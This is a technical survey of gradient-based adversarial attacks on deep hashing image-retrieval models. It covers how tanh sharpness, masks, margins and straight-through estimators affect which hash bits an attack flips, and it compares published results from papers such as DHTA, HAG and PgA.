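| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.291 | 0.100 | 0.092 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.0099 | 97 |
| 10 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.71 | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ |

At α = 0.1 the two bits have nearly equal slopes, but the relaxed values are 0.02 and 0.29, while both real bits are 1. At α = 10 both relaxed values are within 0.04 of the real bits, but the second bit has no influence on the gradient. Its slope is exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, because αz is 30 and tanh rounds to 1 above about 9.

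PGD with sign steps discards the overall size of the gradient. The α at the front of the slope formula multiplies every bit's slope equally, so it has no effect on such an attack. The α inside tanh still matters, because it sets the weight of each bit relative to the others. For outputs z₁ and z₂, the ratio of the slopes is

cosh²(αz₂) / cosh²(αz₁),

which grows roughly as e raised to the power 2α(|z₂| − |z₁|) when both products are well above 1.

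These weights can determine whether the attacker brightens or darkens a pixel. Suppose the attacker wants both bits to become −1, and slightly brightening a pixel raises the first output by one unit and lowers the second by two. At α = 0.1, the two bits have almost the same weight, so the second output's larger change decides the direction and the attacker brightens the pixel. At α = 1, the first bit has 97 times the weight of the second, so the attacker darkens it.

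Which choice is better depends on how far the attack can move the outputs. If the limit ε on pixel changes is too tight to bring the second output down from 3 to below zero, the sharper tanh is better because it gives that output little gradient. With a looser limit, the attack could have flipped both bits, and the sharper tanh may leave the second one unflipped.

A bit has half the weight of a bit at z = 0 when α|z| is 0.88, and a hundredth of that weight when α|z| is 3. At α = 1, the attack therefore works mainly on outputs within about 3 of zero. At α = 0.1, it works mainly on outputs within about 30 of zero, and for outputs well inside that range it is almost the same as an attack with no tanh.

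### DHTA starts flat and sharpens later

In their image attacks, Bai and colleagues set α to 0.1 for the first 1,000 iterations and then to five larger values for 200 iterations each, a schedule they adopted from HAG. If the outputs for the two example bits stayed at 0.2 and 3, the schedule would affect those bits as follows.

| Iterations | α | Slope at z = 0.2 | Slope at z = 3 | Ratio | tanh(3α) |
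|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.092 | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| 1,001–1,200 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.142 | 1.4 | 0.54 |
| 1,201–1,400 | 0.3 | 0.299 | 0.146 | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| 1,401–1,600 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.090 | 5.5 | 0.91 |
| 1,601–1,800 | 0.7 | 0.686 | 0.041 | 17 | 0.97 |
| 1,801–2,000 | 1.0 | 0.961 | 0.0099 | 97 | 0.995 |

For the first half of the attack, both bits get about the same push, which gives distant bits time to approach zero. The later stages concentrate on bits still close to flipping, since bits far from zero by then are either already on the correct side or unlikely to change. This shift is probably part of why the schedule works, although Bai and colleagues don't mention it.

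The same schedule could behave quite differently on another model. Since α and z appear only as a product, a model whose outputs are ten times larger is as saturated at α = 0.1 as the first model is at α = 1. An attacker should check the typical size of |z| before reusing an α chosen for another model.

The schedule also never becomes sharp for small outputs. Bai and colleagues restrict α to values between 0 and 1, and tanh(x) is less than x for positive x, so tanh never brings an output between 0 and 1 closer to its bit. Even at α = 1, an output of 0.2 becomes 0.197, which is slightly further from the real bit. For these outputs, the schedule changes the weights without making the loss more faithful.

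In the video attacks, α stayed at 0.1 for all 500 iterations, so sharpening is not essential to a successful attack. The image results do suggest that it can help:

| Iterations | α at the end | 16 bits | 32 bits | 48 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 | 55.18% | 68.30% | 74.47% | 76.15% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 56.96% | 68.36% | 75.03% | 76.25% |
| 1,500 | 0.5 | 62.81% | 74.11% | 79.28% | 78.71% |
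| 2,000 | 1.0 | 63.68% | 77.76% | 82.31% | 82.10% |

The scores are t-MAP on ImageNet, and the α column assumes that the shorter runs followed the same schedule and stopped early. Scores rose by only 0.1 to 1.8 points between 500 and 1,000 iterations, then by 5.9 to 9.4 points over the next 1,000, during which α increased.

Raising α may have increased the step size as well as sharpening the tanh. If DHTA's steps were proportional to the gradient, as its learning rate of 1 suggests, raising α from 0.1 to 1 made them up to ten times larger for bits near zero. Larger steps at a constant sharpness might have restarted the attack just as well.

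### HashNet sharpens tanh during training

DHTA's schedule resembles the one Cao and colleagues use to train HashNet. They use a continuation method, which solves an easy, smooth version of a problem and then uses the solution as the starting point for a slightly harder one. They begin training with tanh(z) as the last step of the network. Each time the network converges, they raise the sharpness factor and continue from the same weights. They found ten stages enough, and the finished model uses the sign function.

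Continuation improved retrieval when Cao and colleagues compared HashNet with a version that kept an ordinary tanh throughout training and binarised its outputs afterwards. Averaged over four code lengths, HashNet's MAP was 8.1 points higher on ImageNet, 1.4 points higher on NUS-WIDE and 3.0 points higher on MS-COCO.

During training, the weights can adapt each time the tanh becomes sharper. By the end, HashNet's outputs were almost exactly −1 or +1 even before the sign function was applied. The outputs of DHN, an earlier hashing method, were spread over the whole range from −1 to +1.

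Nearly binary outputs shrink the gradient for an attacker who backpropagates through the model's own sharpened tanh. The slope of the tanh at output y is α(1 − y²). With α = 10, the slope is about 0.02 at y = 0.999 and 0.00002 at y = 0.999999.

None of this makes the model robust. An attacker with white-box access can take z, the value before the tanh, and apply a flatter tanh to it. If the outputs are nearly binary only because the final sharpness factor was large, z may be moderate, and an α near 1 will work. If training also made z large, the attacker needs a smaller α.

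In practice, HashNet models have been about as easy to attack as others. Wang, Bai and colleagues attacked six kinds of 32-bit hashing model on NUS-WIDE. HAG cut the HashNet model's MAP from 79.57% to 14.56%, and their own attack cut it to 11.94%. The same two attacks cut the MAP of a model trained with DPSH from 82.20% to 17.18% and 10.57% respectively. These scores don't show how close to binary the HashNet model's outputs were, so a HashNet model with a sharper tanh might still have been harder to attack through that tanh.

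### Bits stuck on the wrong side

Ordinary training can also saturate a model. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Rescuing Deep Hashing from Dead Bits Problem*, studied bits that drift to the wrong end of tanh during training and stay there. The gradient for each bit contains the factor 1 − y², so a bit at −0.999 that should be +1 gets almost no correction. Many hashing methods make this worse with a quantisation loss, a penalty that pulls each output towards the nearer of −1 and +1, even when that is the wrong one.

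An attacker meets the same problem at the first step. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants to flip as many bits of the image's original code as possible, and training has pushed those bits towards the ends of tanh. In a targeted attack, only the bits that differ from the target code need to flip, but they may be equally saturated.

Zhao and colleagues propose a gradient amplifier as a remedy. When |y| is at or above a threshold τ and the bit needs to move towards the other side, the amplifier multiplies its gradient by 1/(1 − τ²). With τ = 0.99, the factor is about 50, which raises the slope to 1 for a bit at 0.99 and to 0.1 for a bit at 0.999. A bit whose stored value is exactly 1 still has a gradient of zero, because the amplifier only multiplies the existing gradient.

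Zhao and colleagues combined the amplifier with a quantisation loss that does not apply to wrong bits. On 48-bit codes for CIFAR-10, MAP rose from 74.18% to 77.48% with DPSH and from 76.30% to 78.59% with HashNet. They tested the combination only in training. An attacker could use the amplifier, but lowering α is simpler and also works for bits that have rounded to 1, if the attacker can access the values before the tanh.

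### Two tanhs in a row

Hashing models often end in a tanh of their own, so an attacker needs to check what the "output" of a model is before adding another. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe this as the typical design, and Wang, Lin and Li build their models the same way. In such a model the output is y = tanh(u), where u comes from the layer before. An attacker who applies DHTA's formula to y gets tanh(α tanh(u)), whose slope with respect to u is

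α (1 − tanh²(αy)) (1 − y²).

The last factor doesn't contain α, so no choice of α can undo the saturation of the model's own tanh. For u = 0.2 and u = 3, this factor alone gives the first bit 97 times the weight of the second. The second tanh raises the ratio to about 220 at α = 1. Lowering α to 0.1 only reduces it to 98, whereas a single tanh with the same α would give a ratio of 1.09.

A flat second tanh also loses fidelity and gains almost nothing in return. Because y lies between −1 and +1, the relaxed value cannot exceed tanh(α), which is 0.76 at α = 1 and 0.10 at α = 0.1. DHTA probably avoided this problem, since Bai and colleagues describe f as ending in fully connected layers and mention tanh only as a replacement for the sign function.

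Like ProS-GAN, the attacks by Wang, Bai and colleagues and by Wang, Lin and Li compute the loss directly from y. This avoids the second tanh and fixes α at 1. Against 32-bit DPSH models, the attack by Wang, Lin and Li needed 100 sign steps to cut MAP from 84.00% to 17.04% on FLICKR-25K and from 82.20% to 9.93% on NUS-WIDE. One tanh at α = 1 evidently left enough gradient in these undefended models. When the gradient is too small, the attacker can remove the model's tanh and use tanh(αu) with a smaller α.

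### Measuring the trade-off in binary networks

The most direct measurements come from research on training binary neural networks. These networks apply the sign function to their weights, and often to the values passed between layers, but their final scores are real numbers. They are usually trained with the straight-through estimator (STE), which keeps the sign function in the forward pass and uses a surrogate slope in the backward pass. In its simplest form, the slope is 1 everywhere, as if the sign function were the identity, f(z) = z.

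Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Estimator Meets Equilibrium Perspective*, argue that earlier work concentrated on making the surrogate resemble the sign function and neglected what this does to the gradients. They measure both. The estimating error is the distance between the real bits and the surrogate's values,

e = ‖sign(z) − f(z)‖₂,

and the gradient instability is the variance of the gradients' absolute values over all the network's parameters,

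s = var(|g|).

They then propose a surrogate that moves gradually from the identity to the sign function. It is the rectified straight-through estimator, or ReSTE:

f(z) = sign(z) |z|^(1/o), with slope (1/o) |z|^((1−o)/o).

At o = 1 this is the identity, and as o grows it approaches the sign function. For the two example outputs, 0.2 and 3, the slopes at o = 3 are 0.97 and 0.16, a ratio of 6. At o = 10 the ratio is 11, and however large o becomes, it stays below 15, the ratio of the outputs themselves. With tanh, the ratio is 97 at α = 1 and grows exponentially with α. A power function therefore weakens the gradient for distant bits much less than tanh does.

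Wu and colleagues made two adjustments for training. The slope grows without limit near zero, so between −0.1 and 0.1 they replace it with a constant, which is about 4.6 at o = 3. They also set the slope to zero wherever |z| exceeds 1.5. That cut-off would give the bit at 3 no gradient, so an attacker using ReSTE on hash codes would have to drop the cut-off or rescale the outputs.

Wu and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10, raising o from 1 to a final value during training. As the final value increased, estimating error fell and gradient instability rose. Accuracy improved, then declined, and the best final value was the same for all three networks. They used 3 in their other experiments. On a ResNet-20, a final value of 3 gave 86.75% accuracy, while 10 gave 82.86% and made the training loss fluctuate wildly between about epochs 600 and 700. With still larger values, training failed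 and did not recover.

They also compared ReSTE with other surrogates on the same network. Two based on tanh reached 84.11% and 85.20%, and the identity reached 84.44%, so a surrogate shaped more like the sign function did not always do better than the identity. Wu and colleagues point out that tanh-type surrogates can be further from the sign function than the identity is, as tanh(0.2) is in the example above.

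The general pattern probably carries over to attacks, but the instability measure doesn't. Doubling every gradient quadruples the variance but leaves every sign step unchanged. If saturation makes every gradient zero, the variance is also zero, so a gradient that is useless to the attack counts as perfectly stable. For an attack, it would be more informative to count the bits with zero slope and measure how much of the total slope comes from the few bits with the largest slopes.

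More recent work has measured how much poor fidelity hurts performance. In *Sharpness Aware Surrogate Training for Spiking Neural Networks*, Nicholson (2026) studied networks whose units output 1 when an internal voltage crosses a threshold and 0 otherwise. He replaced the threshold with a smooth curve in both the forward and backward passes during training, then restored it for testing. A tanh-based attack makes the same switch from smooth curve to threshold when it submits the finished picture to the real system.

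The switch was costly. On N-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits recorded with an event camera, accuracy with the real threshold was 65.7%, although the smooth network did well. Nicholson raised this to 94.7% with a training method that looks for weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss. On DVS Gesture, a set of recorded hand movements, the same method raised accuracy from 31.8% to 63.3%. (The "sharpness" in the paper's title refers to the loss as a function of the weights, and not to the steepness of the surrogate.)

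Nicholson attributes the losses to voltages close to the threshold, where the smooth curve gives an intermediate value but the real unit outputs either 0 or 1. The errors then accumulate over layers and time steps. A hashing model binarises only once, at the end, so its errors can't accumulate this way. But Nicholson retrained the model to close the gap, which an attacker cannot do.

His mathematical guarantees can require a flat surrogate. The curve is ½ + arctan(kx)/π, where x is the voltage minus the threshold and k sets the steepness. The guarantees hold if λ + θk/π < 1, where λ is the fraction of its voltage that a unit keeps from one time step to the next and θ is the largest threshold. If a unit keeps 90% of its voltage and the threshold is 1, k must be below about 0.31 to meet this condition. At that steepness, a voltage one unit above the threshold gives about 0.6, while the real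 output is 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so steeper curves may work well in practice.

### No hashing attack has tested α alone

No published attack on hashing appears to isolate the effect of α. In DHTA's results, α changes along with the number of iterations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a factor also called α in ProS-GAN, but it is unrelated to tanh. It weights how closely the altered picture must resemble the original, and raising it made the changes harder to see and the attack weaker.

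Wang, Bai and colleagues came closest to testing this when they ran earlier attacks in their original form, with 2,000 iterations, and again with 20 sign steps. The scores below are MAP for 32-bit models on FLICKR-25K, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The defended model was trained adversarially, meaning it learned from attacked pictures.

| Attack and model | 2,000 iterations | 20 sign steps |
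|---|---|---|
| DHTA, no defence | 32.63% | 34.21% |
| HAG, no defence | 24.37% | 24.95% |
| DHTA, defended | 53.26% | 55.19% |
| HAG, defended | 45.58% | 52.42% |

On NUS-WIDE and MS-COCO, the two versions of each attack differed by less than two points, with or without the defence. A long run with a carefully staged α therefore seems to add little in most cases. The exception is HAG on the defended FLICKR-25K model, where the short version made the model look almost seven points more robust. The two versions differ in both the number of steps and how they take them, so the comparison can't show whether sharpness contributed to that gap. Testing this would require fixing the model, the target codes, ε and the number of sign steps, varying only α, and counting the real bits that flip.

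## Which bits should the loss push, and is tanh needed at all?

The sharpness factor weights each bit by how far its output is from zero, regardless of sign. A bit that the attacker has already flipped therefore gets the same weight as an unflipped bit equally far from zero. The loss can keep improving by pushing the flipped bit's output further from zero while the unflipped bit's output stays where it is.

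### How the loss improves without flipping a bit

Take an untargeted attack on a model that ends in tanh. Let y be the model's outputs and h the code that the attacker wants to get away from. Write aₖ = hₖyₖ for the agreement at bit k, which is positive while the bit still matches h and negative once it has flipped. The inner-product attack minimises the average agreement. Two altered versions of the same picture might give these values:

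| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ | Average | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 3 |
| Version B | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |

Version A has the better loss, although version B has the larger Hamming distance. From version A, an attack can also keep lowering the average without flipping the fourth bit. If the first three values fell to −0.99, the average would still fall even if the fourth rose from 0.30 to 0.35. Wang, Bai and colleagues object that the plain inner product depends on the sum over all bits, so it doesn't ensure that each bit changes sign.

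The model's own tanh reduces the problem. Its slope is 1 − a², which in version A is about 0.10 for each flipped bit and 0.91 for the fourth, so the three flipped bits account for 24% of the total slope. If the attacker took the inner product with the values before the tanh, all four bits would have equal slopes and the flipped ones would account for 75%. Those values also have no lower limit, so pushing already flipped bits further could lower the loss indefinitely.

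But the slope is just as small for an unflipped bit at 0.95, which the attacker still needs to move.

### Masks and bit-by-bit distances

HAG dealt with this by adding a mask of zeros and ones that multiplies the terms of the loss and removes the bits that need no further push.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A Smart Adversarial Attack on Deep Hashing Based Image Retrieval*, criticise earlier attacks for managing the perturbation badly. Their attack, which later papers call SDHA, uses a "dimension-wise" surrogate for the Hamming distance. The real distance at a bit stops growing once the bit has flipped. A surrogate that does the same for each bit leaves more of the permitted pixel change for the remaining bits, which is presumably the purpose of theirs. The attack also moves the output away from several relevant pictures at once, with weights based on average precision. It needed much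 smaller changes to the picture than earlier attacks to do the same damage to retrieval, in both targeted and untargeted tests.

### PgA: a margin for every bit

The pharos-guided attack (PgA) by Wang, Bai and colleagues is an untargeted attack that combines a mask with weights. Both depend on a margin t between −1 and 0, with a default of −0.8:

mₖ = 1 if aₖ > t, and 0 otherwise
ωₖ = aₖ − 2t if aₖ > t

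The attacker then minimises

(1/π) Σₖ mₖ ωₖ aₖ,

where π is the number of bits whose mask is 1. (The published formula also defines a weight for bits at or beyond the margin, but the mask removes those bits.)

Multiplying out shows what the weights do. For a bit that has not reached the margin,

ωₖaₖ = aₖ² − 2taₖ = (aₖ − t)² − t².

Apart from a constant, this is the squared distance between the agreement and the margin. In version A the mask leaves only the fourth bit, and the loss is (0.30 + 0.80)² − 0.64 = 0.57. In version B all four bits remain and the loss is (−0.40 + 0.80)² − 0.64 = −0.48, so version B now correctly has the better loss.

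A margin below zero protects bits that have already flipped from later steps, which aim at other bits and may drag a flipped one back towards zero. If the attack recomputes the mask at every step, the loss pushes that bit again as soon as its agreement rises above −0.8, well before it flips back. The exact margin seems to matter little on undefended models, where MAP hardly changed as Wang, Bai and colleagues varied t. Once every bit has passed the margin, π becomes zero, so a program has to stop there or avoid dividing by it.

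PgA works directly on y and adds no α of its own, so its gradient still includes the slope of the model's final tanh as a factor. The table compares the resulting slopes with respect to the value before that tanh, assuming that the software also differentiates the weight ωₖ. Treating ωₖ as a constant would change the numbers somewhat, but the loss would still push unflipped bits harder than flipped ones.

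| Agreement | Inner product | PgA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.95 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.6 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| −0.9 | 0.19 | 0 |

Under PgA, an unflipped bit at 0.5 has more than four times the slope of a flipped bit at −0.5, while the inner product gives both the same slope. PgA's weights help much less when an unflipped bit is saturated. Relative to a bit at zero, a bit at 0.99 has 2.2 times as much influence under PgA as under the inner product. The gradient amplifier that Zhao and colleagues designed for training would multiply the saturated bit's gradient by about 50.

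### A target code that also uses unrelated pictures

PgA also changes the code that the attack moves away from. HAG uses the code of the original picture. PgA computes a "pharos code" from related pictures, which share at least one label with the query, and from unrelated ones, which share none. Dividing the published formula by the numbers of pictures gives a simpler version:

h = sign( average of wᵢbᵢ over related pictures − average of bⱼ over unrelated pictures ).

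The weight wᵢ measures how much the two pictures' labels overlap. It is twice the number of shared labels divided by the sum of the two pictures' label counts.

The result can be the opposite of a majority vote. Suppose a bit is +1 in 70% of related pictures and 85% of unrelated ones, and all the weights are 1. The majority among related pictures is +1, so an attacker using the majority code would push the bit to −1. The output would then disagree with 70% of the related pictures but 85% of the unrelated ones, which makes the related pictures relatively closer. The averages in the formula are 0.4 and 0.7, so h is −1 at this bit and the attacker pushes it to +1. The output then disagrees with 30% of the related pictures and only 15% of the unrelated ones. Pushing the bit to +1 is the better choice because retrieval depends on which pictures are closest.

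Wang, Bai and colleagues proved that the formula gives the best possible code by this criterion. *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* and Wang, Lin and Li arrive at nearly the same code, with slightly different weights.

### How much do the mask and weights add?

Wang, Bai and colleagues tested PgA with and without its mask and weights. The scores below are MAP for undefended 16-bit models, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

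| Attack | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.39% | 74.99% | 56.53% |
| ProS-GAN (targeted) | 67.29% | 30.50% | 52.12% |
| DHTA (targeted) | 34.74% | 26.68% | 19.41% |
| HAG | 24.75% | 14.55% | 13.91% |
| Lu and colleagues | 20.50% | 17.09% | 12.07% |
| PgA, no mask or weights | 16.03% | 12.30% | 11.36% |
| PgA | 15.70% | 11.81% | 9.91% |

MAP is an unfair measure for the two targeted attacks. These are designed to retrieve images with a chosen wrong label, but in these datasets such images may also carry the query's true label. A targeted attack can therefore succeed and still leave MAP high.

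On FLICKR-25K, PgA's score is 9.05 points below HAG's, but the mask and weights account for only 0.33 of those points. On MS-COCO, they account for 1.45 of the 4.00 points between the two attacks. Across all three datasets and three code lengths, they lowered MAP by 0.30 to 1.45 points, averaging 0.63.

The rest of the gap could come from the target code, the optimiser or the number of iterations, since HAG ran for 2,000 iterations and PgA for 100 sign steps from a random starting point. Wang, Bai and colleagues also ran the attacks on 32-bit models with the same 20 sign steps:

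| MAP after 20 sign steps | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAG | 24.95% | 15.36% | 15.16% |
| Lu and colleagues | 24.71% | 18.33% | 15.43% |
| PgA | 16.17% | 12.44% | 12.46% |

On FLICKR-25K, PgA led HAG by 8.78 points in this comparison and by 9.19 points when each attack used its own settings on the same 32-bit models, so the optimiser explains little of the lead. The attack by Lu and colleagues depended more on its original settings, with which it scored 19.63%.

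That leaves the target code as the most likely explanation. *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* supports this with an attack that uses nearly the same target code, with an ordinary tanh(αz) and no mask or weights. On 16-bit FLICKR-25K models, it reduced MAP to 14.92%, compared with 22.53% for HAG and 21.82% for the attack by Lu and colleagues. These scores come from separately trained models, so they aren't directly comparable with PgA's, but the attack's lead over HAG is similar to PgA's.

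The mask and weights may add little because the tanh at the end of the model has already removed most of the slope from flipped bits. In version A, flipped bits accounted for 24% of the slope before PgA's mask reduced their share to zero. On raw outputs they would have accounted for 75%, so the mask should make a bigger difference there, but Wang, Bai and colleagues did not test this.

PgA also gave the lowest MAP on all six kinds of 32-bit model that Wang, Bai and colleagues attacked on NUS-WIDE. Its scores ranged from 6.86% for CSQ, which trains codes towards centres fixed in advance, to 15.04% for DCH. HAG's score on DCH was 25.28%. With its usual 100 steps, PgA took 0.04 seconds per picture, compared with about 0.6 seconds for HAG and about 1.7 for the attack by Lu and colleagues.

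### Attacking without tanh

An attacker who has a margin can drop tanh altogether and work with the pre-sign output z, taken from before the model's own tanh if it has one. A simple loss for a targeted attack is

Σₖ max(0, c − hₖzₖ),

where c is a positive margin. A bit contributes nothing once it is on the correct side of zero by at least c. Until then, its slope has size 1 however far it has to travel.

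In the running example, z = (0.8, −0.3, 0.05, 1.2) and h = (+1, +1, −1, +1). With c = 0.5, the four terms are 0, 0.8, 0.55 and 0, so the whole gradient goes to the second and third bits, the two that need to flip. Under tanh with α = 1, the first and fourth bits received 31% of the total slope although they were already correct.

Every wrong bit adds at least c to this loss, so the number of wrong bits cannot exceed the loss divided by c. Here that is 1.35/0.5 = 2.7, so at most two bits are wrong. If the loss is below c, every bit is correct.

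Saturation is no longer a problem because the slope doesn't shrink with distance. A bit at −10 that should be +1 gets as much push as one at −0.1. This can be a disadvantage under a tight limit on pixel changes, because the attack wastes some effort on distant bits that it cannot flip. The attacker also has to choose c to suit the scale of z, as with α in the tanh relaxation. If typical outputs are around 20, a margin of 0.5 does little to stop later steps from flipping a bit back.

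Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast Method for Protecting Users' Privacy in Image Hash Retrieval System*, also avoid tanh, by combining a penalty with a forward–backward method, which handles the smooth and non-smooth parts of an optimisation problem in separate steps. In the usual version for binary codes, the bits are separate variables. The method takes a gradient step on these variables, applies the sign function to the result, and uses a penalty to pull the network's real-valued output towards the new bits. The gradient reaches the pixels through the penalty, so the method doesn't need to differentiate the sign function.

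Huang, Zhan and colleagues compared their method with tanh on two datasets and four code lengths, using two ways of choosing the target code. In 15 of the 16 comparisons, the t-MAP scores differed by less than 0.75 points. On FLICKR-25K with 16-bit codes and one picture's code as the target, their method scored 83.95% and tanh 83.22%. Tanh led by about two points in the remaining comparison, which was the same attack with 32-bit codes. An attack on hash codes can therefore work about as well without tanh, at least on undefended models.

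### A tanh that fitted the data too well

A loss can contain step-like or flat functions other than the one that produces the bits. Xiao and colleagues met this problem when they tried to improve on HAG for hiding private photographs. To keep a photograph's code from landing among another category's codes, they grouped all the codes into clusters and looked for a point far from the dense part of every cluster.

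For each cluster, they counted how many pictures lay at each Hamming distance from its centre and fitted a smooth curve F to the counts. The loss sums F(d)² over the clusters, where d is the distance from the altered photograph's code to the cluster's centre. Minimising it moves the code to distances where few other pictures lie. Each cluster's term in the gradient is multiplied by F(d) and by the slope of F, so it vanishes wherever the curve is flat.

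Xiao and colleagues tried three kinds of curve. A tanh matched the counts almost perfectly, but the gradient vanished for most clusters and the loss did not converge. They suspected that the good fit caused this. Most pictures lie close to the centre and a few form a long tail, so an accurate curve is almost flat over the tail. An exponential also fitted well, but it could shoot up near the centre and make the optimisation unstable. They chose a quadratic, which fitted less well but has a usable slope everywhere except at its minimum.

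The quadratic also gives the attack a target distance from the cluster's centre. If the minimum lies further from the centre than the cluster's radius plus the retrieval threshold (the largest distance at which the system still returns a photograph), no query from that cluster will return a photograph at the minimum. This held for most clusters, although the attack sometimes had to compromise between several of them.

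Finding a photograph by searching every category took 10 to 1,000 times as many queries with this loss as with HAG's approach. At the strictest retrieval threshold, the search averaged about 1.1 million queries on CIFAR10 and 20,000 on Places365. Someone who already knew the right category needed about as many queries as before, or slightly fewer. Xiao and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain came from the quadratic, but the attack could not have used the tanh curve because its loss never converged.

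### PTA: relaxing average precision

The losses so far measure distance to a code, but the attacker cares about the ranked list. PTA, a targeted attack from 2023, optimises average precision directly. *DiffHash* singles it out among targeted attacks because PTA doesn't rely on a representative code.

Average precision contains a step function of its own. For a relevant picture, the share that enters the average is

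(1 + number of relevant pictures ranked ahead) / (1 + number of all pictures ranked ahead).

In the earlier list of a cat, a dog, two cats and a dog, the last cat has three pictures ahead of it, two of them relevant, which gives (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 3/4. The formula counts the pictures ahead by comparing distances in pairs and adding 1 whenever the other picture is closer to the query. This indicator function jumps from 0 to 1 when two pictures change places and is flat everywhere else, so its slope is as useless to the attacker as the sign function's.

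PTA replaces the indicator with a smooth function and computes the relaxed score on a small part of the database. A common replacement in ranking research is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)), where x is the difference between the two distances and τ is a positive number. This is a shifted and rescaled tanh, equal to ½(1 + tanh(x/2τ)). A smaller τ has the same effect as a larger α. It brings the curve closer to the true step but leaves a useful slope only for pairs of pictures whose distances are almost equal.

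The attacker still needs a surrogate for the sign function, because the distances depend on the altered picture's code. The loss pushes a bit strongly if changing it would move pictures with the wanted label past others that are nearly tied with them, and hardly at all if the ranking would stay the same. This direct link to the ranking is useful when the attacker wants a single label. Earlier attacks usually target all the labels of a randomly chosen picture and do worse when the target is only one of them. PTA outperformed them with both kinds of target.

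## What is a straight-through estimator, and when does it differ from a tanh relaxation?

With the tanh relaxation, the attacker computes the loss from tanh(αz) and differentiates that same function. The straight-through estimator (STE), the usual method for training binary networks, computes the loss from the actual binary outputs and uses a surrogate gradient only in the backward pass.

The straight-through estimator's result differs from the gradient of the loss, which is zero. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) calls it a "coarse gradient" and points out that in general it isn't the gradient of any function. For the most common attack on hash codes, however, it is exactly the gradient of the tanh relaxation.

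### From document codes to binary networks

Yin and colleagues trace the idea to the perceptron of the 1950s, a single-layer network with a step at its output. The perceptron's learning rule amounts to giving the step a slope of 1.

The modern version has a direct link to hashing. The slides of *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, a 2012 online course by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, describe a network that gives similar documents similar 30-bit codes. The network's first version added noise to the inputs of the code units during training, which forced the units to be firmly on or off. Alex Krizhevsky later found it easier to let each unit output a random bit that is 1 with a probability set by a sigmoid. The backward pass then treats the unit as if it had output that probability, which has a usable slope.

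Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named the estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*. They credit Hinton's course but describe a simpler rule, which passes the gradient through the step as if the step were the identity function. They tested the rule on a network in which 2,000 random units switch parts of the computation on and off. The network's test error on handwritten digits was 1.39% with this rule and 1.87% to 1.96% with the three other ways of training such units. Multiplying the gradient by the slope of the sigmoid made the results worse.

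Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, added a cut-off. Their rule passes the gradient only where the input to the sign function lies between −1 and +1, and they report that removing the cut-off made performance significantly worse. The three backward rules are:

- identity: slope = 1
- clipped: slope = 1 if |z| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise
- tanh-shaped: slope = α(1 − tanh²(αz))

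| z | Identity | Clipped | Tanh-shaped, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.559 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.305 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.0099 |

The clipped rule is risky in an attack because a wrong bit whose pre-sign output is 1.2 gets no gradient. It can flip only if changes aimed at other bits happen to bring that output back into the range [−1, 1]. Courbariaux and colleagues avoid this problem for weights by clipping them to that range after each update. An attacker can't do the same to the pre-sign outputs, because the network computes them from the pixels.

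Researchers also use "straight-through estimator" to mean different things. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that in some papers it means a slope of 1 and in others an estimator derived for units that output random bits.

### Greedy Hash

Su and colleagues brought the identity rule to deep hashing in Greedy Hash. They start from the bits themselves. If B is the current set of codes and L the loss, the best small change without the restriction to bits is a gradient step, and the nearest code to the result is its sign:

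B_new = sign( B − η ∂L/∂B ),

where η is the step size. A network can't update its codes directly, because they come from its real-valued outputs H. But if H is close to B, a gradient step on H is close to a gradient step on B. Greedy Hash therefore uses B = sign(H) in the forward pass, copies ∂L/∂B to H unchanged in the backward pass, and adds a penalty on the size of H − sign(H), raised to the third power, to keep the two close. Su and colleagues regard this penalty as essential, since it reduces the bias of the copied gradient.

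Greedy Hash argues against the tanh relaxation because a network trained on continuous values is binarised only at test time, when it is too late to correct the resulting errors. HashNet reduces this error by gradually sharpening the tanh, but the sharpness factor can't increase indefinitely. Greedy Hash uses the actual sign function in the forward pass, so the training loss includes the error. On CIFAR-10, retrieval improved faster with Greedy Hash than with DSDH, an earlier method that also keeps real bits during training but updates them one at a time.

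The penalty also affects an attacker. If it works as intended, most outputs of a Greedy Hash model lie near −1 or +1. A tanh with α = 1 has a slope of 0.42 there, which is ample. The clipped rule would work poorly because it passes the full gradient to a bit at 0.99 and none to a bit at 1.01.

### BPDA, the general form for attacks

Athalye and colleagues turned the estimator into a general attack technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It applies to any layer whose gradient is missing or useless:

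1. Find a differentiable function g whose outputs are close to those of the layer.
2. Run the input through the unmodified network and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate, using the slope of g when the gradient reaches that layer.
4. Update the input and repeat.

Some defences clean up a picture before classifying it, so the cleaning layer's output is close to its input. The attacker can then use g(x) = x, which gives the identity STE. Athalye and colleagues warn that BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack, because each step is only approximately right.

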